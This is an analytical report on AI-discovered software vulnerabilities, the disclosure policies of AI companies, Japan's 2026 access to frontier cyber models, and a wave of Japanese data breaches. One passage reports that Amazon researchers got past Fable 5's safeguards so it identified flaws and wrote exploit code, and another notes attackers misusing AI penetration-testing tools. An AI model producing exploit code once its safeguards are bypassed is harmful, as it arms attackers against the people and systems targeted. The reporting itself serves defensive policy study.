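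Cornelißen objects that the quality figures cover only the upper severity levels. Nobody has published how many medium- and low-severity reports a project gets or how many of them are correct, though much of the tedious sorting involves these reports. The testers also worked for Anthropic. Even a report of a real flaw can give the wrong severity, and Anthropic concedes that the scanner sometimes overstates a flaw or misidentifies what a project is supposed to protect against. Anthropic also warns in its terms that a suggested patch may be incomplete or break something that worked.

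The terms also put most of the risk on the project. Maintainers must themselves check every report and patch, and must keep the reports confidential until they have fixed the flaw, while Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000. An unreviewed report has no deadline, though a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later confirms the finding and notifies the maintainers. Until then, a report of a serious flaw can sit unread with nobody following up. A deadline would hardly be fair for a report that may be a false alarm, but without one, maintainers are under less pressure to fix flaws that affect users.

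Cornelißen's other complaint is that the service helps those who need it least. Anthropic's FAQ for *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as built for projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports. A library that two people maintain in their spare time stays in the slow queue, even if many other projects depend on it. This is true, but sending those two people unchecked reports would probably make their situation worse. They need someone to check the reports and help write the patches, which is closer to what the grants are for.

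Anyone else who received the companies' raw findings would also have to review them. A government given 30,000 candidate flaws would first have to find enough reviewers, and Anthropic itself is short of them.

### Who hears before the public

The three companies with the most relevant published rules all report flaws to the software's maintainer first. They differ in how long they then wait and whom else they may tell.

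Anthropic's shorter deadlines apply to reports from January 2027, but the new version of its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic normally accepts the maintainer's view. It also tries to agree on a pace before sending one project many reports. If a flaw follows a pattern that affects many projects, Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties before publication.

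Anthropic names no government as an early recipient, but a public body could still learn of a flaw early if the maintainer does not reply. After 15 days without a reply, down from 30 under the old rules, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator. It does not specify which one, but JPCERT/CC does this work in Japan. Heavy dependence on a program would not get a country earlier notice.

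Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadlines. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings still unpublished after 90 days, with 168 more due to reach that age within a month. It also complained that parts of the policy contradicted each other. Anthropic more or less confirmed the delay in November. It gave maintainers another 30 days for severe flaws that had passed the deadline without publication, and said that from 1 January it would publish those still unfixed, according to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The extra time is understandable given how few patches exist, but it means that some severe flaws have stayed secret for longer than Anthropic originally promised, so early notice of them would have been worth more.

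OpenAI does not commit to fixed dates for publishing flaws. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each report from an automated system, and OpenAI usually waits for the maintainer's consent before publishing. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached or does too little, or if the law requires it. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software and alerts its own teams if it does, so it also gets a form of early notice. According to *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI first published such a policy in June 2025, expecting coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable.

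Of the three, OpenAI leaves the most room for telling governments about flaws. In certain circumstances, it may share information without the maintainer's consent with national response teams, the US agency CISA, and other bodies inside and outside the United States whose job is to receive and pass on such information. IPA and JPCERT/CC both fit that description. But the policy does not entitle any government to receive information or set criteria for choosing among countries, and OpenAI warns that it may depart from the policy.

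Google's Project Zero is the strictest about secrecy before publication, since by default it refuses requests for early copies of its reports. Its disclosure deadline will fall to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Shorter deadlines reduce the time in which early notice is useful. A government that learned of a flaw on the first day would ordinarily have at most a month's lead over the public, and less if a patch came sooner.

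Governments can also learn of flaws from the companies that use the models. At first, Glasswing members had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026, after concern in the US Congress that such limits could hold back defenders elsewhere, Anthropic let them share findings at their own discretion with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure practice (Quartz, 2026). Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists government agencies among the permitted recipients. A bank in the programme that found a flaw in its payment software could therefore warn its regulator, even if the regulator had no access to Mythos and Anthropic handed over nothing. But the bank would have to choose to do so, and it may be reluctant to reveal its own weaknesses.

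The Pentagon confirmed in May that it, too, was using Mythos to find and patch flaws in US government systems. This gives the Pentagon the results of its own searches, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic sends it the flaws found in everyone else's software.

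## May to September 2026: Japan obtains access to the AI models

In April, Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 companies and organisations, including the largest US technology companies, but Japan had no access. By early June, the Japanese government and several financial institutions had access to the model, and some banks had also received a security model from OpenAI. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. By August, government experts in Japan were warning about the risks of relying on AI that a foreign supplier could cut off.

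### The ruling party's emergency proposal

In mid-April, news reports described US officials discussing cyber threats with Anthropic and financial institutions. The reports prompted Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) to draw up an emergency proposal. Masaaki Taira, a former cybersecurity minister who heads the party's cybersecurity headquarters, gave it to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on 14 May. Takaichi called finding flaws "a race against time", according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*.

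In the proposal, the LDP cited a forecast that openly available models as good as Mythos were only a few months away. It wanted the government to start with finance, because financial systems are closely interconnected and work in real time, and then extend the same measures to other critical infrastructure. It also wanted the state to have access to future models, including previews, and the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) and the ministries to work with foreign governments and large technology companies, partly to gather information. That information could include data on unpublished flaws, but the LDP did not explicitly ask for such data.

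In Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), Taira argued that AI developers were beginning to keep their strongest models from the public and give them only to trusted partners, so Japan had to make sure it was not left out. A senior Anthropic official had promised him whatever cooperation the company could give. Taira also wanted the prime minister's office to work with the White House, because the risks now extended to diplomacy and security, which a company cannot judge alone. He said joining with like-minded countries would strengthen Japan's negotiating position.

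Taira expected the companies to help because the LDP had built trust with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and because Japan had avoided the European Union's extensive regulation. The point about regulation is weak, since OpenAI gave European companies similar access before it gave any to Japanese banks, as Reuters reported in late May. Taira was more clearly right about the White House, since the US government had a large influence over when Japan got access to Mythos and whether it kept that access.

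### From Bessent's visit to Mythos access

The main talks were between finance ministers. On 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama in Tokyo and told her that the Japanese government and financial sector would have access to Mythos within about two weeks. Katayama, who is also the minister for financial services, described the promise ten days later, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). Officials of Japan's three largest banks, known as the megabanks (MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank), also met Bessent on 12 May. The US side signalled that it would consider their request for access favourably, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

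The promised two weeks became three. On 29 May Katayama remarked that with such promises, two weeks sometimes turns into four. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript for that day, she guessed at two reasons for the delay: US officials were probably still deciding how to handle an executive order on AI, and Mythos's standing with the Department of War was unresolved.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing. Katayama told reporters that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful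 attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members. The next day, Katayama also referred only to "some Japanese financial institutions", according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. The megabanks are the obvious candidates, since they had made their case to Bessent three weeks earlier.

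While they waited, the banks prepared for flaws that other people's models would find, which they could do without access to any model. The Financial Services Agency, which regulates them, set up a working group of 36 entities that included the megabanks, internet banks, the Bank of Japan and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026). Katayama called it a Japanese version of Glasswing. The comparison is loose, because the group was for sharing knowledge and planning, and the models came through separate agreements. The group's draft measures included deliberately shutting down financial systems during an attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*. On 22 May the agency also asked banks to treat AI as a matter for top management and to be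 ready for many patches in a short time.

### OpenAI's model, Google's tool and the other sectors

OpenAI's model reached the banks a few days before Mythos did. On 29 May Katayama met Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and announced that certain financial institutions had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, as set out in a memorandum. When asked for names, Katayama said only that they were major institutions "of the kind you would imagine". Reuters noted that the newspaper Nikkei had named the three megabanks the day before.

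The Japanese government may also have received the model, but this is less certain. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys Advanced Cyber Defense AI Model in Japan*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage from around 20 May, lists the government and select companies as planned recipients. Katayama's announcement nine days later covered only financial institutions.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests than the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It is not meant to be much better at finding flaws. Ordinary GPT-5.5 will write code that exploits a published flaw only for security workers whom OpenAI has vetted. It will also test the code for them on a deliberately vulnerable program, but it will not attack a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that, which is useful for penetration tests.

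In return, users accept stricter identity checks, phishing-resistant log-ins, and monitoring for misuse, and may test only systems they have permission to test. OpenAI recommends the middle level, GPT-5.5 for vetted users, for most defensive work. The banks' special version therefore probably added less than its name suggests, although GPT-5.5 was a strong model. Katayama considered the access meaningful because Japan previously had no access to frontier AI, and she presumed that Mythos had some additional functions.

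Google became the third supplier on 24 June, when Katayama announced that the megabanks could use CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws, writes patches and automates the rest of the repair. Katayama liked Google's data terms, according to the Financial Services Agency. Google has data centres in Japan, so banks would not have to send their source code abroad, and it does not store customers' data or train on it. Some other companies' terms let them store customer data temporarily.

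| Arrangement | Japanese recipients | Main terms | Critical infrastructure outside finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos (Anthropic), 2 June | The government and several unnamed financial institutions | Members must meet Anthropic's security requirements first | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI), 29 May | Certain financial institutions, reportedly the megabanks; possibly the government | Vetting, secure log-ins, permitted targets only, monitoring | "Select companies", with no sectors given |
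| CodeMender (Google), 24 June | The three megabanks | No storage of customer data or training on it | None announced |

Japan counts 15 critical infrastructure sectors, including electricity and water. In early June the government had not disclosed whether any company outside finance could use Mythos, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Some of these companies may have had access, because the 150 organisations Anthropic had newly admitted worldwide included some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Taira urged the government that week to consider how to extend coverage across critical infrastructure.

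On 29 May, a reporter asked Katayama how power companies and hospitals would benefit from what the banks learned. She expected the lessons to spread through IT vendors, since those that serve the big banks also serve other large institutions. But because the contracts are private, she would not say whether this would work in sectors that lacked the trust banks have with their suppliers. It might work reasonably well for software that many industries share, but it would help a waterworks much less if its pumps run on control software that banks don't use.

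In a joint alert on 18 May, the NCO and eight other government bodies asked these operators to prepare both for faster and larger attacks and for people to find and fix more flaws more quickly than before.

### The US suspension in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of Glasswing members. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both versions off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

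The order was an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology inside the US may also count as a "deemed export". This was the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier AI model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions "national security authorities" without identifying a statute. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern.

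The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and found that less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. If that is right, the order kept little from attackers. The finding also supports Taira's remark in May that Japan could start work without Mythos because some earlier models had similar abilities. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only the flaws in one report.

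Japanese users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. It is less clear what happened to Japan's access to Mythos. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which apparently included the older Mythos Preview. But on 24 June Katayama described Mythos as "currently suspended" and expected it back shortly. Perhaps Japan's members had already moved to Mythos 5.

Either way, Japan probably lost little in practice. Four days into the suspension it was still setting up its testing environment, and Katayama did not consider an interruption "necessarily a major issue", according to the Financial Services Agency. She was more worried that three days of worldwide release might have increased the danger, and Japan had received no precise official explanation from the United States. Katayama added that Japan should get most-favoured treatment if the US government had authority over what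 information was disclosed. She was asking for information rather than to use a model, though she did not mention unpublished flaws.

The United States lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

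Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 in stages, starting with US organisations. The US government approved a set of them on 26 June, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other members in the US and abroad. The announcement gave no date for Japan. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company was offering a successor, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations that apply through its verification programmes.

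A second supplier might not have protected Japan from such decisions. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Japan's reliance on foreign models

On 16 June, while the suspension was in force, the Japanese technology group SoftBank launched a service called Patching as a Service. It uses OpenAI's models and comes from a joint venture between OpenAI and SoftBank's telecoms company. Founder Masayoshi Son told business customers that SoftBank wanted to defend critical Japanese infrastructure and felt obliged to do so. Anton Bridge of Reuters reported that about 50 people were working on the launch and that the company planned to expand the team to around 1,000.

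The planned staff may be the most useful part of the service, because testing and installing patches is slow and a model that finds more flaws adds to that work. SoftBank could also help companies that have no agreement of their own with an AI developer. But the service depends on an American model, so a US order like the one in June could suddenly stop it if applied to OpenAI. SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest backers, with $64.6 billion committed by the end of 2026, so it has a strong commercial reason to promote OpenAI's models in Japan.

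Three days after the launch, the government published a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan, which it had adopted six months earlier to guide its AI policy. Under the draft, Japan would cooperate more closely with foreign government agencies and AI developers on risks such as AI misuse, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. This wording could cover access to models, warnings about attacks or data on flaws, but it does not commit any company to provide them.

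The draft also calls for checking key government systems for flaws, continuing to alert infrastructure operators, and giving the Japan AI Safety Institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats*. The government was aiming for cabinet approval in July.

In August, government experts debating national security policy discussed Japan's dependence on advanced foreign AI. They warned that a supplier might suspend its service and that someone might extract Japanese data through it. They urged the government to secure safe and continuous access and to strengthen AI development at home, according to OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security*, which is also an AI-generated summary.

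Both risks were real by then. Events in June had shown that a service could disappear within hours, even though Japan was a US ally and had negotiated its access at ministerial level. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. This is a reasonable safety measure, but a bank that asks such a model to examine its payment software leaves a record of the software's weaknesses with a foreign company.

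A Japanese model would reduce both risks, but it would have to be nearly as good at finding flaws as the American models, which keep improving. Downloading an open model is quicker than building one. No supplier can switch it off and the data can stay in Japan, but attackers can download it too. Katayama raised this concern in June about open models made in China, and Taira did not want Japan to be overtaken by AI from countries that do not share its values. For now, using several American suppliers is probably the best option, but it does not protect Japan against an order that covers all of them.

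### OpenAI's Daybreak programme: the United States first

On 3 September OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion programme for people who protect critical infrastructure and public services. The sum covers subsidised use of Daybreak, OpenAI's AI for cyber defence, along with training, technical help and partnerships, rather than cash payments. OpenAI expects defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. *OpenAI、重要インフラ防御へ10億ドルの「Daybreak」支援* (三村, 2026) adds that OpenAI had not published the normal price, the subsidy for each organisation or the criteria for choosing among applicants.

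OpenAI's Daybreak programme is for water and sewage companies, electricity suppliers, local governments, regional financial institutions, non-profits and people who maintain open-source software. It would suit many of the organisations left out of Japan's agreements in May and June, which covered its largest banks. But OpenAI gave the United States priority and planned to extend the programme to partner countries in the following weeks. As of 6 September, it had not named Japan as one of them.

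OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary gave the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters an early briefing and demonstration of Daybreak in July. The good relations Taira had described evidently existed, but they had not secured Japan a place in the first round.

Daybreak has two levels, Blue for general defensive work and Red for more sensitive tasks. According to OpenAI, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using it. All of them get access to an AI system, as the Japanese banks did in the spring.

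### Flaws that others have already found

A Japanese bank with Mythos can search its own payment software for flaws, but joining Glasswing does not give it information about the flaws that Anthropic or other members have already found. By early June, the first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and some of these may be in programs that the bank also runs.

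The bank could search for the same flaws itself, but it would have to guess which of its many programs to search, pay for the search, and find people to check the results. Commercial software is harder to search because the bank often doesn't have the source code. If the bank does find a flaw, it still needs a patch from the maintainer, who may have known about the flaw for weeks.

The US government arranged to get information from Anthropic as well as the use of its models. On 30 June, when the suspension ended, the company promised to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse shared by several US agencies, which a presidential order had set up on 2 June. It also promised to give US agencies its reports on attackers before publishing them. Anthropic did not specify which flaws it would share with the clearinghouse or how early. Japan's agreements on Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber and CodeMender,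 as Katayama announced them, included no arrangement for sharing such information.

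## October 2026: data breaches across Japan and the law meant to limit them

Between 1 April and 16 October 2026, Japanese companies reported 2,094 data breaches to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Monthly reports stayed below 200 until June and then rose, reaching 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Four of the October breaches affected more than 10 million people each, while 588 affected fewer than 100,000.

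The reports cover data on about 260 million people in total, roughly twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that many people were counted more than once because several breaches affected them. But the total leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the real number of breaches is probably higher.

Reports of breaches surged in October, but attacks may not have risen as fast. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, but they may discover it months after it begins. Attackers were inside ShopServe, an online-shop service run by EStore, from 21 May to 1 August, and EStore published its final report on 16 October. A single break-in can also produce dozens of reports if the victim holds data for other companies. ASCII.jp's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？*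 (2026) counted 85 disclosures by listed companies and their subsidiaries in the first full week of November, and 56 of them came from an attack on one email delivery service.

Even so, disclosures clearly increased in October. ASCII.jp found 20 in August, 16 in most of September and 60 in the week from 19 October.

### Five of the breaches

Two of the largest breaches that companies announced in October were at the travel booking site skyticket and the barbecue restaurant chain Yakiniku King. Attackers took data on about 14.64 million skyticket customers between 3 August and 4 October, including the card details of up to 6,140 people. Yakiniku King announced on 5 October that data on about 10.79 million members had leaked. These figures come from セカヤサAIブログ's *2026年 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表* (2026), an unofficial list of company announcements. The list does not give the method of intrusion for either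 breach.

Such figures often change as companies investigate. GMO Research & AI, which runs a survey site, first put the number of affected members at about 948,500, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya'da iki şirkete yönelik siber saldırılarda 2,6 milyondan fazla müşterinin bilgileri sızdırıldı*. The final figure was 894,082. The attackers also exchanged some members' reward points for Amazon gift cards.

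A separate attack on another GMO business, Onamae.com Desktop Cloud, affected far fewer people but did more visible harm. The service rents out remote computers, which many customers use to run currency-trading software. GMO Internet Group began investigating on 19 October after an inquiry, and the next day it found a malicious program on customers' servers. It started shutting down the whole service at 4 a.m. on 21 October. The attack may have affected 26,739 servers, and the attackers may have stolen and used the logins to customers' trading accounts, according to FinWave Japan's *GMOインターネットグループ、「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」で不正アクセス 26,739件のサーバーに影響の可能性* (2026). GMO later confirmed that the breach had led to transactions customers did not recall making.

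The attackers demanded about 8 billion yen. GMO refused because paying would not guarantee that they would delete the data. The attackers then threatened that at noon on 27 October they would publish customers' information and launch a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files. That morning, GMO asked its customers to back up their computers, disconnect them from the network and unplug them, according to GMOインターネットグループ's *【重要】「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」への不正アクセスに関する現在の対応について（第8報）* (2026). By then, GMO's employees were travelling the country to collect customers' computers for analysis.

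Two days later, news emerged that the government had asked telecoms operators to block websites believed to carry the stolen data, according to News On Japan's *Japan Blocks Websites Leaking GMO Personal Data*. By mid-November, GMO expected direct costs of 3.05 billion yen (林, 2026, *「お名前.com」不正アクセス、補償申請約30億円に GMOインターネットが決算説明会で謝罪*).

On 22 October GMO was still investigating how the attackers got in. At a news conference on 2 November its chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, acknowledged that the company had failed to act properly on an internal warning about its weakness to such attacks, according to ABC News' *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation* (2026). Experts at a group company had given the warning two years earlier, but nobody had told Kumagai, according to FACTA's *GMO「FX口座被害」／独立した第三者機関による調査・算定が不可欠* (2026). If the attackers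 used this weakness, GMO had ample time to address it before the breach.

The best-documented case is an earlier breach of the Government Solution Service, an IT system shared by ministries. The Digital Agency, which is responsible for the Japanese government's digital services, runs the system. On 25 June the agency noticed that someone was opening large numbers of files through a maintenance worker's account. On 9 July it established that an intruder had entered through a flaw in a VPN device, which connects outside users to an internal network. It then disabled the account and blocked outside access to the device.

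On 11 September, the agency announced in *ガバメントソリューションサービスへの不正アクセスによる職員等の個人情報の漏えいの可能性について* (2026) that about 246,000 records may have leaked. About 189,000 of them concerned officials and other public employees. The rest concerned contractors and individuals who had worked with the ministries, and none concerned ordinary citizens.

The agency installed a patch on the VPN device as part of its first response, but it is unclear whether the patch was available when the attackers got in. The agency has promised to review how it manages vulnerabilities, which suggests it may have missed an available patch, but it has not confirmed this.

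In October the Digital Agency had a second, smaller breach, through a supplier. Studio, which provides a website-building service, told the agency on 16 October that an outsider had got into Studio's cloud systems. Up to 13,323 entries from the agency's web forms may have leaked, according to the Digital Agency's *Studio 株式会社における不正アクセスによる個人情報の漏えいの可能性について* (2026). People had sent them between May 2021 and March 2023, and they ranged from questions about the vaccination certificate app to requests to borrow a mascot costume. The attackers had used a flaw in part of Studio's service and also obtained the key to encrypted data, according to 三村 (2026) in *デジタル庁、問い合わせフォーム最大1万3,323件に情報漏えいの可能性 原因はStudioの脆弱性、復号鍵も読み出される*.

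### How the attackers got in

The table sorts the five cases by cause. The Government Solution Service appears twice because its attackers used both a flaw and an employee's account.

| Cause | Cases | What the victims have disclosed | What is unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched known flaw | Government Solution Service (possible) | Attackers entered through a flaw in a VPN device | Whether a patch was available before the attack |
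| Zero-day | Studio (possible) | The flaw was in part of Studio's own service | Whether Studio knew about it beforehand |
| Poor configuration | None of the five | – | One or more of the unknown cases could belong here |
| Stolen credentials | Government Solution Service (partly) | Attackers used a maintenance worker's account | How they gained control of the account |
| Unknown | GMO Desktop Cloud, skyticket, Yakiniku King | GMO had an internal warning about a weakness | Whether GMO's attackers used that weakness; the way in at the other two |

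Software flaws therefore contributed to at least two of the five breaches. Early notice of the VPN flaw could have helped the Digital Agency if the attackers struck before a patch came out. If a patch was already available, the agency needed to install it, which required no secret information.

Studio's case is different again, because its flaw was in a service that only Studio runs. An AI company would probably have known about the flaw only if someone had used its model to examine that service. Anthropic's published searches have concentrated on open-source software. Warning the Digital Agency would also have had limited use because the agency could not have repaired Studio's systems, though it could perhaps have asked Studio to delete the old form entries.

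Three of the five cases have unknown causes, including the two with the most victims, so the five cannot reliably show how common each cause was across the whole wave. Smaller incidents on セカヤサAIブログ's list had causes that no vulnerability report would have addressed. In late May, for example, someone logged in without permission to 18,253 accounts on a job site, and a railway company left data on about 500 passengers exposed for more than a year and a half.

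On 9 October, the NCO warned businesses that hold large amounts of personal or sensitive data. It had confirmed several cases in which attackers broke into company web systems and stole data (Keitai Watch, *国家サイバー統括室、相次ぐ不正アクセスによる情報漏えいを受け対策強化を要請*, 2026). The NCO advised companies to supervise their contractors and check their access logs (林, *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起*, 2026). This advice is sensible whatever the cause of a breach, and companies can follow it without knowing about any particular flaw.

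### Did the attackers use AI?

AI probably contributed to some of the attacks, but little public evidence shows which ones. Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered" with the help of AI tools, but does not say who thinks so or why. Neither GMO, in its notice of 27 October, nor the Digital Agency, in its notices on its two breaches, attributed the attacks to AI.

By 25 October, JPCERT/CC had updated its alert about the wave of break-ins to include attacks that misuse an AI penetration-testing tool, according to *サイバー対策の関係閣僚会議が初会合* (春夏冬, 2026). Such tools are meant for authorized tests. The AI makes some of the decisions about what to try next, so one person, whether a tester or an attacker, can cover more systems.

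This is reasonable evidence that AI-assisted attacks are happening, but it does not connect AI to any of the five breaches above or show that the attackers used zero-days. A testing tool can also look for old flaws, weak passwords and careless settings, and automation makes it worthwhile to try these on companies that a human attacker would not have bothered with. If most of the October attacks were of this kind, faster patching and better passwords would help more than early notice of new flaws.

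### The two PHP flaws

On 21 October, the day GMO shut down its service, the developers of PHP released fixes for two critical flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to EconoTimes' *Japan Plans AI Cybersecurity Team After Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. The internet company Cloudflare cited an estimate that almost 70% of websites whose server-side language can be identified use it.

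SoftBank temporarily took down the front pages of its mobile brands Y!mobile and LINEMO for emergency maintenance and had restored both by 5:30 p.m. on 22 October. A large telecoms company can complete such maintenance within a day or so, but a small online shop may not know which version of PHP it runs.

There is no public evidence that the PHP flaws caused any of the five breaches, and the dates make a link unlikely for most of them. The intrusion into the Government Solution Service came in June or earlier, skyticket's ended on 4 October, and Yakiniku King announced its breach on 5 October. Studio reported its breach on 16 October and traced it to its own service. GMO found the malicious program one day before the PHP fixes came out.

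A link to GMO is still possible, because attacks on the flaws may have started before the fixes were released. Cloudflare saw attack traffic against its customers while details of the flaws were circulating before publication. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, found no working attack in the demonstration material it examined before the patches shipped, but an attacker could still have built one.

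The PHP case shows why Japan might want early notice. According to OpenAI, the security company Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical PHP flaw. Another company, Wiz, reported both flaws independently. Many Japanese websites run PHP, but their operators learned of the critical flaw only when everyone else did. With a few days' notice, they could have listed their PHP servers and had staff ready to install the fix.

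But the same case supports the argument for telling fewer people. Details got out before the patches did, and each additional recipient would have been another possible source of a leak. Giving outsiders better information would not have solved the underlying problem of slow repairs. PHP's developers had known the cause of one flaw, which involved running out of memory, since 2024. Later reports showed that it could let attackers run code. The PHP Foundation called the slow repair a structural failure and blamed the security team's decision-making and a lack of resources.

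### The 2025 law on active cyber defence

Japan's parliament passed a law against serious cyberattacks on 16 May 2025, more than a year before the October breaches. Its usual short name translates roughly as the Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act. Parliament adopted a second law with it to amend existing legislation. Together they create what Japan calls active cyber defence, under which the government tries to detect attacks early and can, in some cases, disable the servers they come from.

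On 1 October 2026, Japan began requiring 258 designated infrastructure operators, in sectors such as electricity, railways and finance, to report incidents. An operator that becomes aware of an intrusion covered by the law must tell both the prime minister and the minister responsible for its sector, and submit a detailed report within 30 days, according to 春夏冬.

The government planned to apply common security guidelines from the same month, including limits on who can access a system and data backup procedures. The guidelines came out of a July meeting at which Prime Minister Takaichi warned that cyberattacks "do not wait for our preparations", as quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan adopts cybersecurity policy for early threat detection* (2026).

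The part of the law on communications data does not take effect until November 2027. It will let the government analyse technical data about internet traffic, such as IP addresses, for signs of attacks. Until then, the government depends more heavily on information from victims, security companies and foreign partners.

The new reporting duty probably applied to few of the breached companies. The law was not written for businesses like a travel site, a barbecue chain or a website builder, or for retailers such as Muji and Don Quijote, which reported possible leaks in late October. GMO provides internet services, but its rented trading computers are much less critical than a power grid. The airline ANA and Sony Life Insurance, which also reported possible leaks that week, are closer to the sectors the law covers. The Government Solution Service belongs to a government agency, and its breach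 happened before the duty began.

Companies outside the law still have to report leaks of personal data to the privacy regulator. The government can count victims from these reports, but the duty to report is meant to protect the people whose data has leaked. The NCO needs to know how the attackers got in so it can warn other companies with the same weakness, and under the October law it gets this information mainly from the 258 designated operators.

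On 24 October GMO asked government bodies to use active cyber defence against its attackers. The government declined to comment on the case, so it is not known whether they did. Disabling an attacker's server might have interrupted the extortion or the publication of data, but it could not have recovered copies that the attackers had already stored elsewhere.

### The ruling party's proposal and the ethical hacker team

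The ruling LDP had noticed the same gap. In a proposal dated 20 October, its cybersecurity headquarters said attackers were breaking into many companies that hold large amounts of important data but do not have the legal duties of critical infrastructure operators. It wanted these companies to meet a higher standard. The LDP called the situation a grave crisis and the "eve of a cyber emergency".

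The LDP's main demand was a new response headquarters that would meet quickly after a serious attack, led from the prime minister's office with the NCO as its secretariat. The party also wanted new pay and personnel rules so that public bodies could hire top security specialists, greater capacity in the defence ministry to disable attackers' servers, and immediate funding for all of these measures. Party representatives gave Takaichi the proposal on 23 October.

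Around the same time, Industry Minister Ryosei Akazawa announced plans for a team of ethical hackers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The team would use AI and simulated attacks to help small and medium-sized businesses and infrastructure operators. It would be part of IPA and start in November, according to Jiji Press reports cited by EconoTimes.

Such a team could find problems that an AI company's list of flaws would miss, such as a forgotten account or a badly configured server. It would also examine the systems a company uses, which might have exposed the kind of weakness that GMO left unrepaired. But a team at one agency can test only a small fraction of Japan's companies, even with AI, and it relies on the owners to fix what it finds, which GMO's case shows they may not do.

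### The prime minister's instructions of 26 October

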